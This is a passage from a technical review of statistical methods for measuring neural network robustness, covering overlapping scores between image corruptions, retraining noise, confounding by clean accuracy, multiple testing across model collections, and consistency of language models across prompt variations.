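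Later studies also found that adversarial training can either improve or reduce robustness to common corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training can strongly reduce it, especially for fog and contrast. A variant called universal adversarial training slightly improved overall accuracy on ImageNet-C, despite severe losses on some corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of the benchmark, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found that adversarial training beat training with Gaussian noise on every blur, but noise training did better overall. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that ordinary adversarial training can do about as well on common corruptions as AdvProp, a more elaborate method. The average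 effect therefore depends on the training method and the mix of corruptions, and an average near zero does not establish independence.

### The overlapping score

In 2021, Laugros and colleagues turned the train-on-one, test-on-another comparison into a number. For two corruptions, they train three otherwise identical networks: m₁ with corruption 1 in its training images, m₂ with corruption 2, and an ordinary network s. If R₁ and R₂ are a network's accuracy ratios under the two corruptions, the overlapping score is:

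overlap = max{0, ½ × [(R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) ÷ (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) ÷ (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s))]}

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested corruption. The score is 1 if both kinds of training are equally useful for both tests, and 0 if training on one corruption gives no benefit on the other.

For example, in the 2019 blur table, training on zoom blur raised the ratio for defocus blur from 0.61 to 0.89, and training on defocus blur itself raised it to 0.98. Zoom-blur training therefore produced 0.28 ÷ 0.37 = 0.76 of the gain from defocus-blur training. For zoom blur, the ratio was 0.80 for the ordinary network, 0.94 for the defocus-trained network and 0.98 for the zoom-trained network, which gives a fraction of 0.14 ÷ 0.18 = 0.78. The overlap is the average of the two fractions, 0.77.

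The score can exceed 1. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did slightly better on Gaussian noise (0.99) than the network trained on Gaussian noise did (0.98), so that fraction is 1.06.

### How retraining noise enters the score

Retraining any of the three networks would change the score. Let σ be the standard deviation of an accuracy ratio between training runs, d the denominator of a fraction, and q the fraction's value. If the errors of the three networks are independent and small compared with d, the fraction has a standard deviation of about:

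(σ ÷ d) × √[1 + q² + (1 − q)²]

A plausible value for σ is 0.01. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained ResNet-50 five times for each of several methods of altering the training images. The standard deviation of the average error on ImageNet-C ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points across methods. A score for one corruption probably varies more, since averaging over 15 corruptions cancels some of the noise.

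With σ = 0.01, the overlap of 0.77 between defocus and zoom blur has a standard deviation of about 0.04, small enough not to matter much. The noise becomes a problem when the ordinary network already handles a corruption well, because training on that corruption then helps little and d is small. The next table assumes that two corruptions are unrelated (q = 0) and uses denominators from the 2019 results. For brightness, it uses the gain of the network trained on all ten perturbations.

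| Tested corruption | Denominator | Standard deviation of the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Brightness | 0.03 | 0.47 |

The overlap between brightness and Gaussian noise is the average of the last two fractions and would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the denominator could be close to zero by chance, which would make the fraction very large.

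The cut-off at zero turns symmetric random error into an upward bias. If the true overlap is zero, about half of all studies would get a score of exactly 0 and the other half a positive score. The average score would be about 0.10, and one study in ten would get a score above 0.3. The cut-off also hides harm, because if training on noise reduces robustness to contrast and training on contrast doesn't affect robustness to noise, the score is 0, the same as for two corruptions that have no effect on each other.

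Reporting the accuracy ratios alongside the final score would solve much of this, because readers could see which scores have small denominators and which would have been negative.

### Thirty trainings and two architectures

Laugros and colleagues trained thirty networks for ImageNet-C, which took two weeks on a single GPU. With 15 corruptions and two architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, that allows only one network per combination. Including the two ordinary networks would bring the total to 32.

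The researchers infer from the similarity of the two score matrices that the overlapping score does not depend on the architecture. The similarity also offers some reassurance about retraining noise, but they don't quantify how similar the matrices are, and each has 105 pairs of corruptions. Two matrices can look alike because the noise corruptions overlap strongly in both, even if the weaker scores differ a lot. The cut-off also makes the matrices look more alike, since a score of −0.4 in one and −0.1 in the other both become 0.

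Existing data allow a better check of the scores' reliability by comparing each corruption pair's scores from two architectures. For example, a pair that scores 0.50 with ResNet-18 and 0.42 with DenseNet-121 has a difference of 0.08. The square root of half the mean squared difference across pairs gives the typical standard deviation of a single score, including variation from both retraining and architecture. Calculating this separately for corruptions with large and small denominators would show where the scores are reliable.

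If repeating all the trainings takes too much computing time, the ordinary network is the best one to repeat first, because it is used in all 105 scores of its matrix. For unrelated corruptions, it contributes half of the variance of each fraction. Training it five times and averaging its ratios would therefore remove about 40% of each fraction's total variance, and would require four extra trainings per architecture.

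The ordinary network also matters for one of the study's main findings. Laugros and colleagues looked for corruptions that ImageNet-C does not cover, meaning those that have zero overlap with each of its 15 corruptions. They found two, one that masks the edges of the image and one that hides a square region. If the ordinary network happened to be unusually good at handling masked edges, this would lower the overlap between edge masking and every other corruption at once, so the 15 zeros are not independent evidence.

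A test on networks from other laboratories provides better support because it does not depend on the overlapping score. Of four networks known to do well on ImageNet-C, three did worse than a standard ResNet-50 on both new corruptions. Their corruption errors on hidden squares were 69, 71 and 72%, against 63% for the ResNet-50. The fourth, AugMix, did slightly better than the ResNet-50 on masked edges and equally well on hidden squares. A network can therefore do better on ImageNet-C without doing better on these corruptions.

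### From overlapping scores to six categories

In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros and colleagues extended the method to 40 corruptions, which form 780 pairs. Their published code, bds-ailab's *common_corruption_benchmark*, trains the networks on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It then measures their accuracies, computes the matrix of overlapping scores and groups the corruptions into clusters. The instructions give one command for all the training runs and don't mention repeating them with different seeds. If the code trains one network per corruption plus one ordinary network, all 780 scores would come from 41 training runs.

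Clustering puts corruptions with high mutual overlap into the same group, and it requires a rule for when to stop. The four blurs from 2019 show why the rule matters. A simple method joins the two groups with the highest average overlap, and repeats this until no two groups overlap by more than a chosen threshold:

1. Defocus and glass blur overlap most, at 0.97, so they form a group.
2. Motion blur overlaps with these two by 0.82 on average and joins them.
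3. Zoom blur overlaps with these three by 0.76 on average. It joins if the threshold is 0.75 but stays separate if the threshold is 0.80.

Whether blur forms one category or two therefore depends on the choice of threshold, and it could also depend on chance in training. With σ = 0.01, the average of 0.76 has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so if 0.76 were the true value, about one repetition in eight would put it above 0.80. Corruptions near a boundary may therefore change category when the networks are retrained. To identify the stable groups, one could repeat the clustering on retrained networks and count how often each pair of corruptions falls in the same category.

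Other evidence supports grouping similar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of 512 combinations of nine basic image transformations, such as shifting an image or inverting its bright pixels. They used the internal features of a separate network to measure how closely the transformed training images resembled each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks trained on images more like the corruption tended to have lower error on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The 512 combinations are not independent, though, because they all draw on the same nine transformations.

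The same study's results for glass blur differ from those in the 2019 tables, where it overlaps almost completely with defocus blur. For the training methods that Mintun and colleagues compared, glass blur behaved more like a noise, probably because it moves pixels at random. The two studies used different image sizes and training, so a category may hold in one setting but not in another.

### Testing the categories on 21 models

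Laugros and colleagues checked the six categories on 21 models. Robustness to two corruptions correlated at 0.67 on average when both came from the same category, and at 0.10 when they came from different ones. The test is fair because the categories came from separate networks, trained for the overlapping scores.

The average correlation of 0.10 between different categories does not show that any two categories are independent. For a single correlation of 0.10 across 21 independent models, the Fisher interval runs from −0.35 to 0.51. An average of 0.10 can also combine very different values. Six categories form 15 pairs, and if five pairs correlated at 0.5 and ten at −0.1, the average would be 0.10.

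Averaging over many pairs of corruptions does make the average more precise, but only up to a point, because all the correlations come from the same models. Suppose that each category reflects a single underlying trait, that the corruptions are spread evenly over the categories, and that the 21 models are independent. The standard error of the average between-category correlation would then be roughly:

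| Models | Corruptions | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 40 | 0.06 |
| 21 | Unlimited | 0.06 |
| 81 | 40 | 0.03 |

Once a study has 40 corruptions, adding more barely reduces the standard error, but quadrupling the number of models halves it. With 21 models and 40 corruptions, the 95% interval for the average would be about −0.02 to 0.22.

Under the same assumptions, the difference between 0.67 and 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.07. This is strong evidence that scores on corruptions within a category correlate more than scores on corruptions from different categories. It does not establish that corruptions from different categories, such as noise and a change of brightness, are unrelated.

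Many of the 21 models are also related. The code compares networks trained for robustness with what bds-ailab calls their plain counterparts, and two networks with the same architecture and mostly the same training data are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. In the extreme case of ten near-identical pairs and one other model, the sample would contain only 11 independent models, and the interval for a single correlation of 0.10 would widen to between −0.53 and 0.66. The contrast between categories would remain even then, because its standard error would rise only to about 0.10.

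The pairing matters more for some robustness scores than for others. Subtracting a plain network's result from its robust counterpart's removes what the two have in common. But if several robust networks share one plain counterpart, an unusual result for the plain network shifts all of their difference scores in the same direction.

### Does covering more categories predict natural robustness better?

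The categories are meant to help build synthetic benchmarks that track robustness to natural changes in images. Laugros and colleagues generated many benchmarks at random from the 40 corruptions and correlated the 21 models' scores on each with their scores on natural test sets. For ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies them, the average correlation was 0.667 for benchmarks that covered two categories and 0.701 for those that covered all six. Laugros and colleagues take this as evidence that covering more categories makes a benchmark better at predicting natural robustness.

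The bds-ailab instructions are to generate 1,000 benchmarks per setting, for example with two corruptions from each of the six categories. Averaging over them ensures that the result does not depend on a lucky choice of corruptions. If correlations had a standard deviation of 0.05 between benchmarks, the average of 1,000 would have a standard error of 0.0016, and a difference of 0.034 would look far too large to be chance.

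That tiny standard error applies only to these 21 models. Every benchmark uses the same models and the same ImageNet-A scores, so if six-category benchmarks happen to do better with these models, all 1,000 results will reflect that chance advantage, and so would another 1,000. This is Hurlbert's pseudoreplication, with benchmarks in place of beetle samples, because the unit of replication for a claim about image classifiers in general is the model.

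With 21 models, the 95% Fisher interval is 0.33 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.667 and 0.39 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.701. The intervals overlap heavily, but this doesn't properly test whether the correlations differ, because both use the same models and share much of their error. The uncertainty of the difference depends on how closely the two kinds of benchmark agree across models. The table treats each average as the correlation for one typical benchmark and assumes that the models are independent.

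| Correlation between the two benchmarks | 95% interval for the difference of 0.034 | Models needed to detect it in 80% of studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.11 to 0.18 | About 690 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 to 0.08 | About 75 |

With 21 models, the difference would be significant only if the two benchmarks correlated at about 0.995 or more. They would then rank the models almost identically, so a laboratory's choice between them would hardly matter.

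A direct test would resample the models in pairs of results, keeping each model's scores on both kinds of benchmark together:

1. Pick 21 models at random from the 21, allowing repeats. If several models share an architecture or a plain counterpart, pick whole families of models instead.
2. For the chosen models, correlate the score on every two-category benchmark with the ImageNet-A score, and average these correlations. Do the same for the six-category benchmarks.
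3. Subtract the two-category average from the six-category average.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Using the same models for both averages in each resample keeps the interval from being too wide. If a resample leaves out a model that did exceptionally well on ImageNet-A, both correlations might fall by 0.05, but their difference would barely change. The test needs only the accuracies that the study already computed. If the models fall into only a few families, the interval will be unreliable, for the same reasons as in the bootstrap with five runs.

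The comparison also has to keep the number of corruptions fixed. With two corruptions per category, six categories make a benchmark of 12 corruptions and two categories make a benchmark of only four. The larger benchmark may track natural robustness better just because it averages out more of the peculiarities of single corruptions. A fairer comparison would use six corruptions from each of the two categories, so that both benchmarks have 12.

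Even if six categories predict ImageNet-A slightly better, the result may not extend to other models and natural test sets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which tested 204 models, found that robustness to synthetic disturbances often brings little or no robustness to natural ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that results on this question conflict because synthetic corruptions help only with natural changes that resemble them.

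There is better evidence that coverage affects which training methods look robust. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about as difficult on average for an ordinary network. They compared ordinary training with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, using five training runs for each. Patch Gaussian reduced the average error from 58.1% to 49.3% on ImageNet-C, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new benchmark. The standard deviations between runs were at most 0.4 points, so retraining noise cannot explain the difference between gains of 8.8 and 1.1 points.

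## Correlations across large collections of different models

A correlation computed from 21 models has a wide confidence interval. Using dozens, hundreds or thousands of models narrows it. But the models in these collections also differ widely in their accuracy on ordinary images, which can distort the correlation between two robustness scores.

### How overall accuracy creates a correlation

Suppose accuracy under noise and accuracy under fog each correlate at 0.9 with clean accuracy across many models, and nothing else connects them. Models that do well on clean images will tend to do well on both tests, so noise and fog accuracy will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Clean accuracy is a confounder here, a third variable that affects both scores.

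The partial correlation estimates the relationship among models of equal clean accuracy:

partial correlation = (r_NF − r_NC × r_FC) ÷ √[(1 − r_NC²) × (1 − r_FC²)]

Here N, F and C stand for noise, fog and clean accuracy. If both scores correlate at 0.9 with clean accuracy, three similar-looking results have very different meanings:

| Observed correlation between noise and fog | Partial correlation |
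|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −0.58 |

Differences in ordinary accuracy may have inflated the correlations reported for video. Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness to small changes across video frames and accuracy under colour changes such as brightness and saturation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* controlled for ordinary accuracy and found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5, though it also used more carefully cleaned videos, which may explain part of the difference. One network in its collection, trained on images with altered saturation, lost 1% accuracy when saturation was altered, compared with 12% for an ordinary network, but their drops on video were similar, at 18% and 19%.

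Whether to control for accuracy depends on the question. Someone choosing among finished models can use the raw correlation, because they do not need to know why a model does well on both tests. A claim that robustness to noise leads to robustness to fog requires evidence that general accuracy does not explain the correlation.

### Thirty-nine models and a permutation test

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* applied 23 robustness measures to 39 models from 12 groups. The models' accuracies on eight robustness datasets had high rank correlations with one another, which supports the claim that a model near the top on one of these tests is usually near the top on the others. The researchers used a permutation test, outlined in the first section, to test for shared structure beyond ImageNet accuracy.

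A permutation test shuffles the data to show what chance alone would produce. The noise and blur scores of the five models in the first section correlated at 0.87. The blur scores can be assigned to the five models in 120 orders, and 10 of these give a correlation at least as strong, in either direction. The p-value is therefore 10 ÷ 120 = 0.083. The test assumes that any model could equally well have had any of the scores, but it does not require the scores to be normally distributed.

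For the 39 models, the procedure had five steps:

1. For each robustness measure, fit a straight line that predicts a model's score from its ImageNet accuracy.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The remainder, called the residual, is positive if the model did better than its ImageNet accuracy suggests.
3. Find the principal components of the residuals and record the share of the variance that each of the first four explains.
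4. Shuffle each measure's values among the 39 models, separately for each measure, which destroys any link between measures. Find the principal components again, and repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Compare the real shares with the shuffled ones.

The shuffling is necessary because the first component explains the most variance by definition, so it looks important even when it only reflects accidental correlations. With 23 unrelated measures of equal variance, each contributes 1 ÷ 23, or about 4%, of the total, but among 39 models the first component would explain about 12% by chance.

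Only the first component of the real data clearly exceeded its shuffled counterpart. This is evidence that the residuals share some structure, but not necessarily a general resistance to disturbances. The two video datasets each supply an ordinary accuracy and a stricter score from the same videos, and shared test material can make residuals agree. Residuals would also agree if several scores had similarly curved relationships with ImageNet accuracy, because fitting straight lines to similar curves leaves similar residuals. The amount of training data could also explain the shared structure. At least 12 of the 39 models were trained on image collections much larger than standard ImageNet, and the same study found that more pre-training data improved results on all its robustness datasets when the network was large enough.

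The failure to find a second component is weaker evidence. If three of the 23 measures shared a second kind of robustness and their residuals correlated at 0.35, their common component would explain only (1 + 2 × 0.35) ÷ 23 = 7% of the variance, even with unlimited models. With 39 models, the first component explains 12% by chance, so the test would usually miss the shared robustness. With 1,000 models, that chance level would fall to about 6%, and the test could detect it.

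The comparison is also stricter for the second component than for the first. If the first component of the real data explains half the variance, only half is left for the others. In the shuffled data, the first component explains so little that the second still explains about 11% of the total. A real second component that explained 9% would fail the test, even though only about 6% would be expected by chance after the first had explained half. A fairer test would remove the first component before shuffling again.

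The same study asked whether robust models also transfer well, meaning that they adapt to new tasks from 1,000 labelled examples. Average robustness and average transfer performance correlated at 0.73. After the researchers subtracted ImageNet accuracy from average robustness, the correlation fell to 0.12. The Fisher intervals depend on how many independent models the collection contains:

| Correlation with transfer | 39 independent models | 12 independent groups |
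|---|---|---|
| Average robustness (0.73) | 0.54 to 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.92 |
| Average robustness minus ImageNet accuracy (0.12) | −0.20 to 0.42 | −0.49 to 0.65 |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, because many of the models are closely related; thirteen, for example, belong to the BiT family. Either way, 0.12 does not rule out a moderate relationship. Subtraction is also a cruder correction than a fitted line, because it assumes that each extra point of ImageNet accuracy adds exactly one point of robustness.

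### Effective robustness across 204 models

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* used a much larger collection, with 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and about a billion predictions in total. It separates robustness from accuracy with a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For a model f, acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the changed test. The function β gives the normal accuracy on the changed test for a model with a given standard accuracy. The researchers estimated β from 78 models with ordinary training on ImageNet. They converted both accuracies to the logit scale, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], where the points lay closest to a straight line. They then fitted that line and converted its predictions back to accuracies.

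EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which was also trained on 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points, to 79.7%, on the new photographs of ImageNetV2. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so the model's effective robustness was 1.1 points.

A network with positive effective robustness can still perform worse than an ordinary one. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of consistency across video frames, meaning they were more accurate than expected from their low standard accuracy. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the networks they came from. The study therefore also reports this difference in accuracy, which it calls relative robustness.

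Among the ordinary models, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 with an r² that rounds to 1.00, and accuracy on ObjectNet with an r² of 0.95. Any two tests this closely linked to standard accuracy will correlate strongly with each other, whatever disturbances they contain.

The researchers then correlated effective robustness to synthetic changes with effective robustness to natural ones, leaving out the ordinary models. For ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 with average accuracy under corruptions and −0.05 with accuracy under attack.

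Controlling for accuracy removes most of the real differences between models, so noise matters more. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranged only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points. With 10,000 test images, a model near 70% accuracy has a sampling error of up to 0.46 points. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, the scores' reliability would be 0.67. Correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.24 to 0.29, so sampling noise is not enough to hide a strong relationship.

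The choice of models makes a larger difference. For ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, the correlation with corruption robustness was 0.35 across all models but 0.76 among those with a robustness method other than adversarial training. The low overall figure combines groups with different relationships, so it does not show that corruption tests are uninformative within each group.

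### Testing 315 correlations at once

The study also lists the correlations of 45 synthetic measures with seven natural tests, 315 in total. If all the true correlations were zero, about 16 would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 315 tests, the p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 315 ≈ 0.00016. Excluding the 78 ordinary models leaves at most 126 models, and fewer for the attacks, which the researchers did not run on every model. The table shows how strong a correlation must be to count as significant.

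| Independent models | One test at the 5% level | Bonferroni correction for 315 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 0.175 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The second row is included because the models are not independent. Twenty-seven of them were made by applying one method to nine networks, with three filter sizes for each, and variants of the same network add little new information.

About 200 of the 315 correlations exceed 0.175, far more than the 16 expected by chance, and about 150 exceed 0.33. The correction therefore does not change the general finding that some synthetic measures are related to some natural ones, but matters most for individual entries. In the ImageNetV2 column, 25 of the 45 correlations would be significant if tested alone, but only six or seven reach the corrected threshold.

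The ImageNet-A column has only one correlation beyond 0.175 in either direction, −0.33 for a weak adversarial attack. With 45 tests, chance alone would produce about two such correlations, so this one looks like an accident. Someone who saw only that entry might conclude that resistance to weak attacks harms performance on ImageNet-A.

Choosing the highest of many correlations also exaggerates its size. If all 45 measures had a true correlation of 0.3 with a natural test, and their errors were independent, the highest of the 45 correlations observed across 126 models would be about 0.48 on average. The strongest correlations with ImageNetV2 were 0.56 for brightness and 0.55 for saturation. Both would probably be somewhat lower in new models.

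Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here, because many of the measures are nearly duplicates, such as the in-memory and on-disk versions of a corruption. A permutation test can take this into account:

1. Keep each model's 45 synthetic scores together, and its seven natural scores together.
2. Shuffle the sets of natural scores among the models.
3. Calculate all 315 correlations and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
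4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed as the threshold.

Neither method solves the problem of related models or shows what causes a correlation. On the stricter video test from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, effective robustness correlated at 0.80 with robustness to JPEG compression and at −0.61 with robustness to contrast changes. Both correlations would remain significant after any reasonable correction. But adversarially trained networks do well on video consistency and badly on contrast, so this group alone may account for much of the negative correlation. The study also found that networks trained on altered brightness or saturation had no substantial effective robustness on new datasets, even though brightness and saturation were the two best predictors for ImageNetV2.

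### Every architecture in one small design space

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested thousands of models instead of hundreds, using NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small image classifiers built for research on automated network design. All its networks share the same outer structure and repeat a small block called a cell. Each of a cell's six connections can be one of five operations, such as a convolution, an average or no connection at all. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are distinct.

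All the networks had the same training scheme, with only random flips and crops of the images. Jung and colleagues tested them on four kinds of attack and on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at five severities. They compared rankings with Kendall's correlation, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs that both tests rank the same way − pairs they rank differently) ÷ all pairs

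For the five models in the first section, the noise and blur rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs of models and disagree on two, so Kendall's τ is 0.6. Spearman's correlation for the same data is 0.80. Kendall's values are usually smaller, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

Jung and colleagues describe model rankings under different corruptions as mostly uncorrelated, based on severity 3 of CIFAR-10-C. Sampling error cannot explain the low correlations, because with 6,466 independent models, the confidence interval around a Kendall correlation near zero would extend less than 0.02 to either side. If the claim concerns only NAS-Bench-201, no interval is needed, because the study covers every distinct architecture in it.

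The analysis still uses only one trained network per architecture and dataset, so part of each score reflects the random seed. This noise weakens the measured correlations. Testing thousands of architectures makes the average effect predictable but does not remove it. Retraining a random sample of, say, 100 architectures with new seeds would be enough to estimate it.

A strong overall trend is also possible when scores on individual corruptions correlate only weakly with each other. In Jung and colleagues' plots, average corruption accuracy rises fairly steadily with clean accuracy. If each of 15 corruption scores correlated at only 0.25 with clean accuracy and the scores were otherwise unrelated, any two of them would correlate at 0.06. Their average would still correlate with clean accuracy at 0.71, because averaging cancels the variation specific to each corruption.

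Because the design space is narrow, the results only support a claim about changing the connections in one kind of small network under one training scheme. They can't show what happens with transformers, larger training sets or adversarial training. Some results did not even carry over between image datasets. When Jung and colleagues ranked the same architectures by accuracy under multi-step attacks on different datasets, the correlations between the rankings were near zero or negative.

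### Averaging correlations over tasks

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used an even larger collection in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuning more than 31,000 networks and testing them on 172 pairs of datasets. In each pair, one dataset resembled the fine-tuning images and the other differed from them. The pairs cover ten tasks, such as recognising animals in photographs from wildlife cameras.

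The relationship between accuracy on the two datasets took four typical forms:

- In some pairs, accuracy on the second dataset rose steadily with accuracy on the first.
- In others, networks with almost the same accuracy on the first dataset differed widely on the second.
- Sometimes every network failed on the second dataset, however well it did on the first.
- Sometimes there was no clear pattern.

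The nearly perfect linear relationship between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy is therefore one of several patterns. Wenzel and colleagues never saw accuracy on shifted data clearly decline as accuracy on the original data rose, so they still recommend choosing the most accurate network.

Other correlations changed sign between tasks. Calibration error measures how far a network's stated confidence differs from its actual success rate. The paper reports a strong positive correlation between calibration and accuracy on the changed data for the wildlife task, but a strong negative one for a task with satellite images. If these values were 0.7 and −0.7, their average would be zero, which would wrongly suggest that calibration is unrelated to accuracy on either task.

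An average correlation over tasks should therefore be reported with the correlation for each task, or at least their spread. Suppose that correlations over ten tasks average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the ten tasks are a fair sample of other tasks, the 95% interval for the average is −0.16 to 0.56. Fine-tuning another 31,000 networks on the same tasks would hardly narrow this interval, because the sample size for a claim about tasks in general is the number of tasks.

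The number is even smaller for a claim about architectures, because all 31,000 networks started from nine pre-trained models, one for each architecture. They provide detailed evidence of how fine-tuning settings affect these models, but only nine starting points for comparing architectures.

### Positive across recipes, negative within them

Correlations across these collections mainly describe differences between recipes, not between seeds of one recipe. The next example, with three recipes and four seeds each, shows how much the correlation across recipes can differ from the correlation across seeds of one recipe. The numbers are accuracies in percent, with the seeds in the same order for both tests.

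| Recipe | Noise accuracy | Fog accuracy | Correlation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37, 39, 41, 43 | 47, 49, 43, 45 | −0.6 |
| B | 47, 49, 51, 53 | 49, 53, 47, 51 | 0 |
| C | 57, 59, 61, 63 | 63, 59, 61, 57 | −0.8 |

Average noise and fog accuracies are 40 and 46 for recipe A, 50 and 50 for B, and 60 and 60 for C. These averages correlate at 0.97. Across all 12 networks, the correlation is still 0.83, because the recipes differ much more than the seeds do.

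Subtracting each recipe's average from its four scores and correlating the 12 remainders isolates the relationship within recipes. The correlation is −0.47, with a 95% interval of −0.85 to 0.23. The interval is based on 10 observations instead of 12 because the three averages were estimated from the same data.

The positive correlation supports using noise scores to choose a recipe when fog matters too, but not to choose a seed. A laboratory that picks recipe C and keeps the network with the best noise accuracy gets 63% under noise but 57% under fog, the lowest fog score of the four. Training each recipe only once would not reveal this. The seed studies described earlier, which mostly found weak correlations between different tests, are therefore compatible with strong correlations across architectures.

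Three recipes are enough to illustrate the difference but not to establish a correlation, since the Fisher interval requires more than three observations. A study could train 20 recipes with five seeds each. That would give 20 observations for the claim about recipes and, if the relationship across seeds is the same in every recipe, 81 for the claim about seeds.

### Language models: accuracy and consistency

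The same distinction matters in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, where Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that language models become robust on a task once they master it. They tested nine models on six datasets, from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They took 100 examples from each dataset and presented each example in 24 configurations, with changes such as paraphrases, different worked examples, random added text or a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output).

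A model counts as robust on an example only if all 24 answers agree, whether or not they are correct. Each point in the main analysis is one model on one dataset, which gives 9 × 6 = 54 points. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, equivalent to a correlation of 0.96.

If all 54 points were independent, the Fisher interval would be 0.93 to 0.98. But each dataset contributes nine points, and the datasets differ greatly in difficulty. If only the six datasets counted as independent, the interval would be 0.68 to 0.996. The relationship is strong either way, but it mainly shows that models answer more consistently on easier datasets.

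The overall correlation is less useful for choosing a model for a given task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of the model gpt-oss differed by one point in performance, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of the examples and the smaller one on 56%. This 22-point gap in consistency is more than three standard errors, so the choice of 100 examples is unlikely to explain it. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge such differences but consider them modest beside the overall trend. They cite an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, where models with similar performance usually had similar robustness. One could test the relationship between models directly by subtracting each dataset's average from both scores, as in the recipe example.

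A model that is always right always gives the same answer, so high accuracy alone could produce high consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues check this against a random baseline, in which a model is right with probability p in each of 24 configurations, independently of the others. The chance that all 24 answers are correct is then p²⁴, which is 38% at 96% accuracy and below 1% at 80%. On IMDB, where accuracies were 95% to 97%, the baseline predicted consistency of 33% to 54%, but the models achieved 81% to 94%.

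This rules out one trivial explanation but leaves another. The baseline treats every question as equally hard, but a model may know some answers firmly and guess the rest. On questions with four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the others at random will score 60 + 40 ÷ 4 = 70% and be consistent on about 60% of the questions. A model that knows 80% will score 85% and be consistent on about 80%. Performance and consistency are then perfectly correlated, and both models are far more consistent than the baseline predicts, even though they differ only in how much they know and have no separate ability to withstand rephrasing.

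That is close to Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' argument that task competence drives robustness. But it means a high correlation follows partly from how the two scores are defined. A stronger test would measure performance and consistency on different questions from the same dataset, and compare models that are equally accurate.

They also suggest that very high performance indicates that a model is ready for reliable use on a task. But even on IMDB, between 6% and 19% of the reviews got at least one different answer across the 24 configurations, which is a reason for some caution.

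## How the choice of severity levels changes a correlation

Most of the correlations described so far come from scores at one disturbance strength or from averages over a few strengths. Choosing different strengths can change the correlation, even for the same models.

### Noisy and rotated digits

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested how well robustness at one strength predicts robustness at another. They made ten noisy copies of MNIST's handwritten digits, raising the standard deviation of the noise in equal steps from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.8 at level 10 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). In another dataset, the digits are rotated by 10° to 80° in steps of 10°.

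The noise experiment used networks trained only on clean digits and level 1, either in the ordinary way or with one of more than 20 methods meant to help networks cope with unfamiliar conditions. For each method listed below, the three networks out of 20 that did best at level 4 were also tested at levels 5 and 6. The table gives their mean accuracies in percent.

| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
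|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, SD | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

The VREx networks lost half their accuracy with one more step of noise. A laboratory that chose between CAD and Mixup at level 4 would pick CAD, which led by 0.9 points, but Mixup was 5 points better at level 5 and 11 points better at level 6. CAD's lead is smaller than the stated uncertainty of CAD's average, so the results at level 4 probably don't separate the two methods.

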